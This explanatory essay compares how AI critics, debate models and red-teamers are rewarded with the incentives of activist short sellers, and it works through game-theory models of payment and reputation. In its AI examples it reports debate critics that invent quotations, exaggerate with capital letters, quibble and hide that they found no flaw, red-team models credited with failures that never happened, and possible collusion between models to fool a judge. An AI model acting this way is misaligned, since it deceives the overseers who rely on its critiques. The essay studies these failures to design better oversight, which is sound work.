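# Paying AI critics to find real flaws, with lessons from activist short sellers

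## How AI critics and activist short sellers are paid

In research on AI oversight, a critic is an AI model or a person whose task is to point out flaws in another's work. AI systems now produce more text, code and argument than people can check, and some of it is too difficult for the people checking it. Critics help because a flaw is easier to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. A judge, which may be a person, model or body, decides whether to accept each criticism, and in most arrangements that decision also determines what the critic earns. A critic can therefore earn by finding real flaws or by persuading the judge to accept criticisms that are minor or false.

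Activist short sellers have faced a similar temptation for about thirty years. They bet that a company's share price will fall and then publish reasons why it should. Ljungqvist and Qian (2014), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, call Manuel Asensio the pioneer of the practice; his firm began publishing reports on overvalued companies in 1994. Short sellers' accusations are public, and in many cases so is what later happened to the companies. AI critics have no record that long, which is the main reason to look at short sellers.

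### Three kinds of AI critic

A person who finds a flaw may be rewarded with money, while a model's reward in reinforcement learning is a number used only to train it. The model produces many outputs, a scoring procedure assigns each one this number, and the training software adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Some models learn to write critiques for people to read. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. It takes a question and an answer and returns comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the answer. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into answers and then rated several critiques of the altered code. A separate "reward model" learned to predict those ratings, and CriticGPT was rewarded for critiques that this model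 scored highly.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three other ways to reward a critic: scoring the critique alone, scoring how much the revised answer improves on the original, and scoring the critique and revision together. Scoring the critique alone can reward polished advice that helps nobody, and scoring the improvement can reward a useless critique if the revision happens to be better.

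Debate is an oversight method in which AI models argue against each other before a judge whose verdict sets their reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Google DeepMind in which a single model plays both parts. As solver it answers a mathematics problem, and as critic it attacks the answer. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic's reward therefore rises only when the solver's falls, even if the answer is correct.

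The developers do not intend to use this critic after training; they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the exchange. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, because they care only whether the contest produces a sound solver. CriticGPT can't be allowed to lie, because people read its comments and act on them.

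A red-teamer is a person or model whose job is to make a system fail, for instance by getting a chatbot to break its rules. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, distinguish manual red teaming, in which people write the hostile prompts, from automated red teaming, in which models or templates generate them, and note that testers often combine the two. People can do this work for prizes. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored a contest with $300,000 in prizes. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) raised the reward in its biology programme from $25,000 to $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of defeating the safeguards in the company's test.

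An automated red-teamer's reward is also a number. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that is rewarded for "eliciting a valid failure", while the defending models are rewarded for resisting and finishing their original tasks. Someone has to define what counts as "valid". For human testers, the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March does this in part by requiring a tester who hijacks another user's AI agent to show that the attack works at least half the time.

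### A short sale in numbers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains how short selling works in *An Introduction to Short Sales* (2026). Suppose a share trades at $100. The short seller borrows one from a broker and sells it, and then has $100 and owes one share. The seller publishes an accusation, and the price drops to $80. The seller then buys a share at that price and returns it to the broker, which traders call covering. The seller keeps $20, less commissions, interest on the borrowed share, and any dividend that fell due in the meantime. If those come to $2, the profit is $18.

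Now suppose that investors are unconvinced and the price rises to $130. The short seller received $100 for the share and pays $130 to buy it back, losing $30, or $32 with the fees. The most a short seller can make on this share is $100 before fees, if the company becomes worthless, but the possible loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising.

Most activist short sellers are too small to push a price down by their own trading. Ljungqvist and Qian studied 17 who targeted US-listed companies between 2006 and 2011. These activists were individuals and small firms trading mostly with their own limited capital, often in shares that were unusually expensive to borrow. They depended on existing shareholders finding their case convincing enough to sell, so they posted detailed reports free of charge and disclosed prominently that they would gain from a fall in the price.

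A short seller's profit depends on when the price moves as well as which way, because it becomes final on the day the seller covers. If the price falls from $100 to $80 on the day of publication, the seller can cover that afternoon and keep the $20, even if the company disproves the accusation a month later and the price returns to $100. A seller with a true accusation can lose money if shareholders ignore it, the price rises, and the seller runs out of cash before the facts come out.

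### Payment for being believed

In each of these arrangements, the critic is rewarded when an audience believes the criticism. CriticGPT was rewarded when a model of human raters scored its critique highly, and the debate critic is rewarded when a weaker model votes against the solver. The short seller profits when shareholders sell. Truth helps the critic only as far as it makes the audience more likely to believe the criticism. It can help a lot, because a programmer can run the code and watch it crash, and a forged invoice is hard to explain away. But it helps less when the judge is in a hurry, knows less than the critic, or cannot check the facts. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes "apparent wins", where a judge credits a red-team model with a failure that never happened.

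Tying the reward to a known correct answer only partly closes this gap. A critic that guesses whether a solution is right or wrong will be correct half the time. As *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out, a critique with bad reasoning and a lucky verdict therefore often earns as much reward as a sound one.

In 2016, the cybersecurity firm MedSec believed it had found security flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, and it took its research to Muddy Waters, a short-selling firm. According to NDTV's *University study finds flaws in criticism of St Jude cyber security*, Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares and agreed to pay MedSec a licensing fee plus a percentage of any profits. Part of MedSec's income therefore depended on how far St. Jude's share price fell, and the severity of the flaws affected that part only through investors'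 reactions.

### Five kinds of distortion

Distortion is criticism that misleads. In markets, "short and distort" means publishing misleading negative claims about a company to profit when its share price falls. There are five kinds of distortion, and a judge who checks only whether each statement is true will miss several.

Invention means asserting a flaw that does not exist. In 2018 the SEC brought a case against the hedge-fund adviser Gregory Lemelson, alleging that he spread false statements about Ligand Pharmaceuticals to drive down its shares. The law professor Joshua Mitts describes the case in *Short and Distort* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The AI debate opponent that Kenton and colleagues trained with a deliberately weakened judge routinely made up direct quotations. Invention need not be a tactic. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that were not in the code, much as language models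 make up facts in other tasks.

A critic who exaggerates has something to report but claims more than the evidence supports. St. Jude accused Muddy Waters and MedSec of worse, but exaggeration is closer to what the outside reviewers described. The report said that hackers could take control of St. Jude's heart devices, and it predicted a massive recall (The Washington Times, 2016). The shares fell by as much as 10% that day. Within a week, a University of Michigan team had tried to reproduce the attacks and concluded that the report did not prove its claims (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). Kevin Fu, one of the reviewers, said, "We're not saying the report is false, we're saying it's inconclusive", which leaves the charge of exaggeration unsettled. In a cruder example from AI, Brown-Cohen and Kenton found their critic using bold type and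 capital letters to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

A trivial objection is accurate but does not matter. In debate training, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of mathematics problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, and this occasionally won it a vote or two. The closest equivalent in markets is a report that presents figures investors already have as a discovery. Reinterpreting old figures can be valuable, so such a report is trivial only if its interpretation adds nothing. Ljungqvist and Qian found that shareholders mostly ignored reports without new facts. Bounty programmes try to exclude trivial findings through their rules. For example, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty does not cover tricks that only make a model use rude language.

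Misleading by omission is harder to police, because every sentence in a report can be true. A report might correctly state that a company has lost its largest customer, but leave out that two new customers of the same size have signed contracts. Similarly, in one of their prompts, Kenton and colleagues told the critic that if it could find no mistake, it should not suggest that the solution was correct, and should direct the judge to whichever part deserved the most attention. The judge would then not learn that the critic had looked for a mistake and found none.

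The last kind, hidden interest, concerns the critic's motives, and the criticism itself may be sound. In 2024 the SEC issued an order about Anson, an investment firm whose fund had paid publishers of negative reports a share of its trading profits in exchange for seeing their work early. The fund left this out when it described its strategy to its own investors. In AI testing, the interest often leads to too little criticism instead, since a developer's own staff may be testing a product that the developer wants to release. Ahmad and colleagues give this as one reason to bring in outsiders, who reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Brown-Cohen and Kenton raise the possibility that two models that already have bad aims could collude in a debate to fool the judge.

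### Precision and recall

A critic can fail by raising false alarms or by missing real flaws. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, 20 of them flawed, and three critics review them.

| Critic | Outputs reported | Real flaws found | False alarms | Flaws missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
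| Cautious | 10 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 90% | 45% |
| Eager | 40 | 18 | 22 | 2 | 45% | 90% |
| Reports everything | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

The cautious critic is almost always right but misses more than half of the flaws. The eager one finds nearly all of them but causes 22 wasted investigations. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed flaw is compared with a false alarm, so the answer differs between a pacemaker and a spelling checker. Payment affects how cautious or eager the critic is. If a careless judge pays for every report, the critic earns the most by reporting all 100 outputs.

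McAleese and colleagues found the same trade-off. Longer critiques covered more real problems but also contained more invented ones and more nitpicks. They had contractors score these qualities separately, because a critique that catches a serious bug but adds a false claim may be more useful than one with two correct quibbles.

For short sellers, only precision is easy to measure. Researchers can estimate it by collecting published accusations and counting how many proved true. Measuring recall would require a list of every company that deserved an accusation, including frauds that nobody has noticed.

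### Where the comparison breaks down

Short sellers lose money when they misjudge the market, whereas a model that writes a bad critique gets a low score but has nothing to lose. Designers can imitate the short seller's risk by making the reward negative when the critic's claim turns out to be false. But short sellers can also lose money on a true accusation, because the price can rise anyway. Some people in the business don't take this risk. The publishers who worked with Anson took a share of the profits from trades that the fund had financed.

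A named short seller also has a record that investors can check before deciding whether to sell. Pseudonyms weaken this check. Mitts describes writers on the investment website Seeking Alpha who switched to a new pseudonym once readers stopped trusting the old one. A model in training is more like those writers than like a well-known firm. The judge that Kenton and colleagues used was frozen throughout, so earlier bluffs did not affect how it judged new ones.

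Short sellers also risk being sued over their reports. St. Jude responded to the 2016 report with a lawsuit, and MPR News' *St. Jude sues short-seller over heart device allegations* (2016) lists defamation, conspiracy and market manipulation among the suit's claims. Nobody can sue an AI model, though the law may reach the company that trains it. That threat influences the company's managers, but it affects the model's reward only if they build it in.

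Human red-teamers fall somewhere in between. They risk their time more than their capital, but applicants to OpenAI's biology programme must give their name and affiliation and sign a confidentiality agreement. Gray Swan bars contestants from future competitions if they knowingly let an AI agent run out of bounds.

The AI side has an advantage because its designers choose the critic's reward and can change it. They can also plant flaws in advance, as OpenAI's contractors did with bugs, so they know what a good critic should find. Short sellers can't be tested this way because nobody can plant known frauds in the stock market.

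## Theory of paying a single critic

Setting a critic's reward means deciding how much the critic earns when the judge accepts a claim and how much it loses when the judge rejects one. These amounts and the judge's error rates determine which claims are worth making. Here we assume the critic has no rival advocate to answer it and cares only about its average reward.

### When reporting pays

Let R be the critic's payment for an accepted claim and L its loss for a rejected one. The judge accepts a true claim with probability h and a false one with probability a, where h > a if the judge has any skill. Before reporting, the critic believes the flaw is real with probability p.

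The judge will then accept the claim with probability ph + (1 − p)a. The critic gains R if that happens and loses L if it doesn't, so it breaks even when the chance of acceptance equals L/(R + L). Solving for p shows that reporting pays when

p > (L/(R + L) − a) / (h − a).

Suppose the critic earns R = 100 for an accepted report and loses L = 50 for a rejected one, and the judge accepts real flaws with probability h = 0.9 and false ones with probability a = 0.1. The critic breaks even when its report has a one-in-three chance of acceptance, which requires the probability p that the flaw is real to be about 0.29. A critic that is 40% sure of a flaw earns 13 on average by reporting it, and one that is 20% sure loses 11. Reporting an invented flaw (p = 0) loses 35 on average, and would be profitable only if the judge accepted more than a third of baseless claims.

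A designer can make the critic more cautious by raising the penalty, L. If L is zero, the threshold is below zero and the critic does best by reporting everything. Raising L to 100 moves the threshold to 50%, and raising it to about 285 moves it to 80%.

But the same penalty can also deter a critic from reporting a real flaw. Suppose the flaw is subtle, such as a fraud that shows up only when somebody compares a company's filings in two countries, and the judge recognises such flaws only 30% of the time (h = 0.3). With R and L as before, a critic that is certain of the flaw loses 5 on average by reporting it. Cutting L to 40 turns this into a gain of 2, while inventing a flaw still loses 26. Any L between about 11 and 43 would make reporting a real flaw profitable and inventing one unprofitable. If the judge also accepted 30% of baseless claims about such filings, true and invented claims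 would earn the same at any L, so the designer would need a better judge.

Suppose also that a thorough check costs the critic 10 and settles whether an output is flawed. With the original numbers, reporting a real flaw earns 85 on average. If 20% of outputs are flawed, each check earns 17 on average and is worth making. If the system improves until only 5% are flawed, a check earns about 4, so the critic stops checking even though flaws remain. R would have to rise to about 228 to make checking worthwhile again, but a critic that skipped the check would then gain by reporting anything it thought more than 10% likely to be a flaw.

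### Payment before anyone checks

Short sellers often collect their profit before anyone has established the facts. Suppose a false claim earns D at once, but the payer holds back a share f of it for a while. An audit follows with probability q and always exposes a false claim. The critic then forfeits the held-back money and also loses a stake, S. On average a false claim earns D − q(fD + S), so deterring it requires

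S > D(1 − fq) / q.

If D is 100, the payer holds back half, and audits cover one claim in ten, the stake must exceed 950. Auditing half of the claims lowers the required stake to 150. Holding back more money helps much less than auditing more often. If audits still cover only one claim in ten, withholding the entire 100 lowers the required stake only from 950 to 900, because nine in ten false claims are still eventually paid in full.

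Large stakes keep out critics with little money. An independent researcher who can afford to lose only 200 is deterred from lying only if audits cover more than 40% of claims. Large stakes also make the auditor's mistakes expensive. If one audit in twenty wrongly refutes a true claim, an honest critic with 950 at stake loses 1,000 about once in every 200 claims. The average loss is only 5 per claim, but a single loss of 1,000 could put a small firm out of business.

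For a short seller who covers on the day of publication, f is zero. The seller posts no deposit either, so S is whatever they later lose through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, that loss must be more than ten times the profit to deter a false report.

### Reputation as a stake

A critic that plans to publish again risks losing its readers' trust. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an adviser whose motives the listener doesn't know. The adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it can then gain by using that credibility to mislead the listener.

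Suppose an honest report earns a short seller 20 on average and a fabricated one earns 100. The seller publishes once a year and values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so all future honest reports are worth 180 today. Fabrication brings in an extra 80 now. If exposure would end the business, fabrication pays only when the chance of exposure is below about 44%. An impatient seller who values next year's income at half of this year's would fabricate even if exposure were certain, because all future honest reports would be worth only 20 today.

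Exposing a dishonest critic is rarely so clear-cut, because honest critics make mistakes too. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to people who have private but imperfect information about an asset. When an announcement turns out to be wrong, the public can't tell whether the speaker lied or was mistaken, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly and never be fully found out. Barbosa (2011), in *Manipulation and Information Acquisition*, explains that the opportunist in this model needs a reputation to move prices, so he usually tells the truth and manipulates only occasionally.

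Investors learn slowly whether a short seller is honest. Suppose honest sellers' accusations prove right 80% of the time and opportunists' 60%, and investors think a seller is equally likely to be either. After one failed accusation, they should put the chance that the seller is honest at 33%. If the next accusation proves right, that chance rises to only 40%. A short seller with a mostly accurate record may therefore have lied in some accusations.

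Some lying could survive even if listeners could check every past claim. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei 2020) models a sender who faces a series of new listeners. Each listener sees all of the sender's earlier messages and whether they were true, but not how much the sender dislikes lying. Suppose that 30% of companies are flawed, that investors sell only if a message persuades them, and that they think the sender may be someone whose dislike of lying is half as strong as their desire to be believed. By Pei's formula, a very patient sender with no scruples can get investors to sell at most about 49% of the time. Since only 30% of companies are flawed, at least 19 of those 49 percentage points come from sound ones. The sender mixes truth with lies, and can rebuild a reputation after exploiting it. Other outcomes of the same game are less favourable to lying.

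In these models, listeners need some reason to believe a speaker. Benabou and Laroque assume that some speakers are simply honest. In *Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders*, Gelsomini drops that assumption and finds that prices can still respond to a trader's disclosures if the trader values future profits enough. Traders who know nothing may bluff by buying or selling at random and announcing the trade. Those who rarely have real information are the most tempted to bluff, because they have fewer profitable future disclosures to put at risk.

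Barbosa shows that a second source of information can keep a speaker honest even without a reputation. His trader takes a position, makes an announcement and closes the position once the price has moved. If investors have only the announcement and believe it fully, the most profitable announcement is the same whatever the trader knows, so they have no reason to believe it. If they also have independent information, it will tend to support a true announcement and contradict a false one. The trader then earns more by telling the truth more often, and would even prefer well-informed investors because they make his announcements credible. In the terms used earlier, independent information raises h relative to a.

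Penalties for manipulation have a similar effect in Barbosa's model, as long as the regulator has evidence of it. But if the regulator punishes a poor track record, which may be due to bad luck, the trader may prefer to say nothing. Barbosa sees signs of this after a 2003 settlement in which ten investment banks paid $875 million in penalties over biased research. Later studies found that analysts' recommendations became less informative overall, and many banks replaced their five-grade rating scales with three grades, which are harder to get wrong. The settlement also separated research from investment banking and funded independent research, so fear of punishment is only one possible cause.

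### Disposable names

Reputation works as a stake only if the critic can't abandon it. The short seller who gains an extra 80 from a fabrication risks future income worth 180. But a seller who can publish under a new name that readers trust just as much loses none of that income when exposed, so the reputational part of L is zero and fabrication is always profitable. Mitts, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that pseudonymous authors manipulated when they had few past price reversals or no history.

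Readers can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses a game in which strangers meet in pairs, each can cooperate or cheat, and anyone can take a new name for free. Cooperation survives if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built a record. In the short-selling example, readers would have to ignore the first six reports under any new name, because the seller loses about 74 after five ignored reports, which is less than the 80 gained by fabricating, and about 84 after six.

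This protection is unfair to honest newcomers because readers ignore their first six warnings. Friedman and Resnick prove that nothing does substantially better when names are free and a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes. They consider an entry fee for each name, which makes a fresh start costly but shuts out people who can't pay. They also propose an identifier that an issuer gives each person only once per community, without other members learning who holds it. This could suit a whistleblower who needs to hide from an employer but wants readers to see their track record. For an AI critic, the identifier would have to belong to the company that trains it, since the company can rename a model whenever it likes.

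### Paying for probabilities

Under the contracts described so far, a critic that is 60% sure of a flaw can only report it or stay silent. Letting the critic state a probability would give the judge more information, but some payment rules would reward exaggeration. Suppose the critic receives 100 times its stated probability if the flaw is real, and 100 times one minus that probability if it isn't. A critic that is 60% sure then earns 52 on average if it says 60%, but 60 if it says 100%.

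A proper scoring rule pays a critic the most, on average, for stating what it really believes. One example, related to the Brier score used in weather forecasting, pays 100 minus 100 times the squared error. If the critic states a probability r that the flaw is real, it receives 100(1 − (1 − r)²) when the flaw is real and 100(1 − r²) when it isn't. If the critic believes the probability is p, its average payment is highest when r equals p. A critic that is 60% sure earns an average of 76 by saying 60%, 67 by saying 90% and 60 by claiming certainty. Over many claims, this favours calibrated critics, whose 60% claims prove right about 60% of the time.

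The quadratic rule also pays nearly 100 for saying that an obviously sound output is probably sound. To avoid paying for easy answers, a designer can pay only for improvements on an existing estimate. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) describes a standard way to do this, the logarithmic market scoring rule. The rule uses an automated market in contracts that pay 1 if a claim is true. The contract's price serves as the current probability and rises as people buy. A constant, b, determines how much money it takes to move the price.

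Suppose b is 100 and the market price implies a 20% chance of a flaw, but a critic believes the chance is 70%. The critic does best by buying until the price reaches 0.70, which costs about 98. It makes a profit of about 125 if the flaw is real and loses the 98 if not, so it expects to gain about 58 on average. Buying beyond 0.70 would lower that average, and a critic that agreed with the market would have no reason to trade.

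Scoring rules have two serious weaknesses here. First, they require the designer to know the truth. If the designer has only the judge's verdict, the critic is paid for predicting that verdict, so a critic that is certain the subtle flaw is real, but knows the judge accepts it 30% of the time, would do best by stating 30%. Second, they assume that the critic has no other interest in the answer. Under the quadratic rule, a critic that is 60% sure gives up only 16 by claiming certainty, so a short seller who could gain more than 16 from the resulting fall in the share price would still exaggerate.

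### Paying inspectors for each violation

When fewer outputs were flawed, the critic in the earlier example stopped looking. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) found a more serious version of this problem in a model of "regulatory markets", in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private inspectors to show that they meet the targets. An inspector can be thorough, which costs 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, or cursory, which costs nothing and never catches one. Companies can see which kind of inspector they face before deciding whether to be safe.

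Bova and colleagues compared two ways for a government to pay inspectors. A "bounty" pays only when an inspector catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every inspector but takes the money back if the government finds that the inspector missed a violation. With a payment of 1.2, inspectors earn the following:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, cursory | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, cursory |
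|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the inspector is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the bottom row, which matters most, a thorough inspector frightens companies into behaving safely, so it finds no violations and collects no bounties. It would do better to be cursory, and the companies would then become unsafe again. A bounty of 2 would make thoroughness profitable against companies that are always unsafe, but no bounty is large enough to make it profitable in the bottom row. The vigilant payment does make thoroughness the better choice there, because a thorough inspector keeps its money when companies behave safely and a cursory one loses it when they don't.

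The top row shows a weakness of vigilant payment. If companies are always safe, even a cursory inspector earns the full 1.2, so inspectors can grow complacent until unsafe behaviour returns. Some inspectors in Bova and colleagues' simulations remained cursory for this reason. The scheme also depends on a government that can discover violations the inspectors missed, so somebody still has to audit. One way to audit a critic that reviews code is to plant known bugs in the code.

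How far the result applies depends on whether the developer or model under inspection can react. A bug in finished code remains there after its owner hires a thorough reviewer, so a bounty can still pay for finding it. But a developer that expects thorough review may write safer code next time, and a model in training may adapt to its critic. These cases are closer to the bottom row.

The model's payoffs leave out false accusations, since an inspector either catches an unsafe company or doesn't. Vigilant payment therefore encourages recall without testing precision, and in practice an inspector who fears losing money over missed violations might report every doubtful case. Bova and colleagues warn separately that inspectors paid by bounty could fake or exaggerate violations, especially when companies are trying to be safe. They add that a rating system can act as a hidden bounty if inspectors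 who report more violations get higher ratings and more work.

### Paying critics to say what would change their minds

A critic that only states a probability gives the judge nothing to investigate. In January 2026, Brown and McCormick described their Carroll mechanisms, which are meant to pay people for their reasoning as well. A participant who backs a claim can also name a second claim that would change their mind, and their support for the first then counts for more. For example, a short seller might allege that a company invented its sales and promise to withdraw the accusation if bank records confirm the payments. Other participants could bet that the seller won't keep the promise.

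People can make promises that will never be tested. A participant could, for example, offer to change their mind if the Earth proved to be flat. Brown and McCormick conclude that participants should gain the extra influence only when the second claim looked likely at the time and later lost support, while the market became more convinced that the claim was relevant. Even then, sincerity is hard to check, because if the bank records fail to confirm the payments, nobody learns whether the short seller would have withdrawn. The bets against insincerity may add little, and wealthy participants could use them to drive out sincere participants.

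Brown and McCormick tried two ways of granting the extra influence, and traders could exploit both for profit. One effectively lent participants money to buy more of the claim they supported, and no version of its safeguards prevented the exploit. The other artificially raised the price of that claim and charged the cost to everyone in the market. A person with two accounts could use one to trigger the price rise, sell from both and leave with other traders' money. Trades under the ordinary logarithmic rule can't be exploited this way, but the added reward removed that protection. So far the project has produced a useful list of requirements but no working payment scheme. Brown and McCormick leave open whether a working scheme would have to rely on participants' reputations, which would bring back the problem of disposable names.

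## Theory of paying opponents to argue

Adjusting a single critic's payment can't make up for a judge who believes true and invented claims equally often. Paying an opponent to answer the critic can change how often the judge is wrong. The opponent can supply facts that the critic left out or point to the step where the critic went wrong, but it can also mislead the judge.

### Rivals who can hide facts but not invent them

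In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In their model, a party can withhold information but can't falsify it, because the decision maker can check whatever the party discloses.

A suspicious decision maker may not need a second party. Suppose an auditor privately gives a company between one and five stars, and the company can publish the rating or stay silent. If investors know that a rating exists, a five-star company will publish. Silence then implies four stars at most, so a four-star company publishes too. The same reasoning applies to each lower rating until only a one-star company has nothing to gain by publishing, so investors can work out every rating.

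This fails if investors don't know about the rating or don't ask why the company is silent. If they treat every silent company as a three-star one, companies with one or two stars will hide their ratings and be overvalued. A short seller who has seen the ratings would publish only those ratings, while companies with four or five stars would publish their own. Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known.

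The parties' interests therefore matter more than their number. Two short sellers attacking the same company both gain by hiding good news, so the second has little reason to report what the first left out. The company is a more useful opponent. If a short seller's report mentions a lost customer but leaves out two new ones, the company can publish the new contracts. Investors must still be able to check that the contracts are real, or they can only guess whom to believe.

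### Paying each side for its own cause

Milgrom and Roberts assume the parties already have the information. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) is about how to pay people to find it. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates that model in a simple form. A decision maker might, for example, tighten a safety rule, loosen it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for tightening, for loosening, for both or for neither. If the decision maker receives both kinds of evidence or none, the rule stays as it is. Payment can depend only on the decision, because outsiders can verify the decision but not how good the evidence was.

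Suppose that searching for each of two opposing kinds of evidence costs 10 and succeeds 40% of the time. A single neutral investigator receives a bonus whenever the rule changes. If it searches for both kinds, it finds both 16% of the time. In those cases the findings cancel out, the rule stays the same, and the investigator gets no bonus. The bonus must be at least 125 to make the second search worthwhile, and the decision maker then pays at least 60 on average for work that costs 20. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no payment based on the decision would persuade one investigator to do both.

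Now suppose the decision maker hires two advocates. One receives about 42 if the rule becomes tighter, and the other receives the same if it becomes looser. An advocate wins only by finding evidence when its opponent finds none, which happens 24% of the time if it searches and never if it doesn't. Each therefore earns 10 on average by searching, which just covers its costs, and the decision maker gets both searches for 20 instead of 60.

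Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that the decision maker has to commit to these payments in advance. But the advantage of advocates doesn't depend entirely on tying pay to the decision. *Partisan Advocates* also analyzes contracts that reward the information itself, and finds that partisan agents are still cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

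Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can hide or forge evidence. If hiding were possible, the payments would lead a neutral investigator who found evidence for both sides to hide one side's, because reporting both earns nothing and reporting one earns the full bonus. An advocate would have no reason to hide evidence for its own cause, but it would hide any evidence it found for the other side, and the decision maker would have to rely on the opponent to find that evidence.

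Forgery is a bigger problem. An advocate who forges evidence at no cost wins 42 whenever its opponent has found nothing, or 25 on average. In those cases the opponent has no reason to expose the forgery, because it is paid only if the rule changes in its favor, and exposure only restores the existing rule.

Beniers and colleagues propose an arrangement that would help here, although they designed it for another purpose. One advocate searches first, and the second advocate's payment depends on the result. If the first produces evidence for tightening the rule, the second earns 25 for getting it left alone. Searching in turn avoids the overpayment that occurs when both advocates search at the same time, but it makes the decision slower or leaves less time for each search. If the first advocate forged evidence, the same payment would give the second a reason to expose the forgery. It would also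 give the second a reason to call genuine evidence forged, so the judge would have to be able to tell the difference.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI models by having them debate each other. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that said the most useful true things. The reward is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so each model gains from exposing any lie that would otherwise let its opponent win. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both can give the same answer. In Google DeepMind's version, however, the critic must always attack the solver's answer.

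Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of objections and replies rather than a full comparison of the two places. If both players are strong, the one with the better answer should win.

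Debate between opponents can save a judge a great deal of work. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. Checking her total directly would mean testing a huge number of candidates. She also states how many primes lie in each half of the range, and these counts must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob, her opponent, says which. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

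The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. For real models and human judges, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question to settle by experiment. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) adds that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum game but does not formally analyse it.

Irving and colleagues ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, but it could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them succeeded. The honest player still won for 88.9% of the images. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar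 didn't have to commit to a digit, so making a critic state its accusation precisely can matter a lot.

The liar did best when claiming that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was because players could reveal only bright pixels. The lie was easy to refute in principle, but an honest player couldn't show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. Human judges may also reject a sound refutation that conflicts with what they already believe.

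### Flaws that nobody can locate

Sometimes the honest side knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can run a fast test which shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than anybody can wait. The honest debater has to pick a range to challenge and will almost certainly pick a wrong one.

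A short seller could be in the same position with a company that reports impossible profits through 500 subsidiaries. The short seller may be sure that some of the accounts are false without knowing which. If the judge accepts only specific accusations, the company can protect itself by becoming more complicated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

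If the honest debater guesses among ten subclaims in each of five rounds, it will find the flaw in only one debate in 100,000. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one solution, a debate in which the honest side earns more on average even with limited computing power. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that for a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

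### Paying for well-placed doubt

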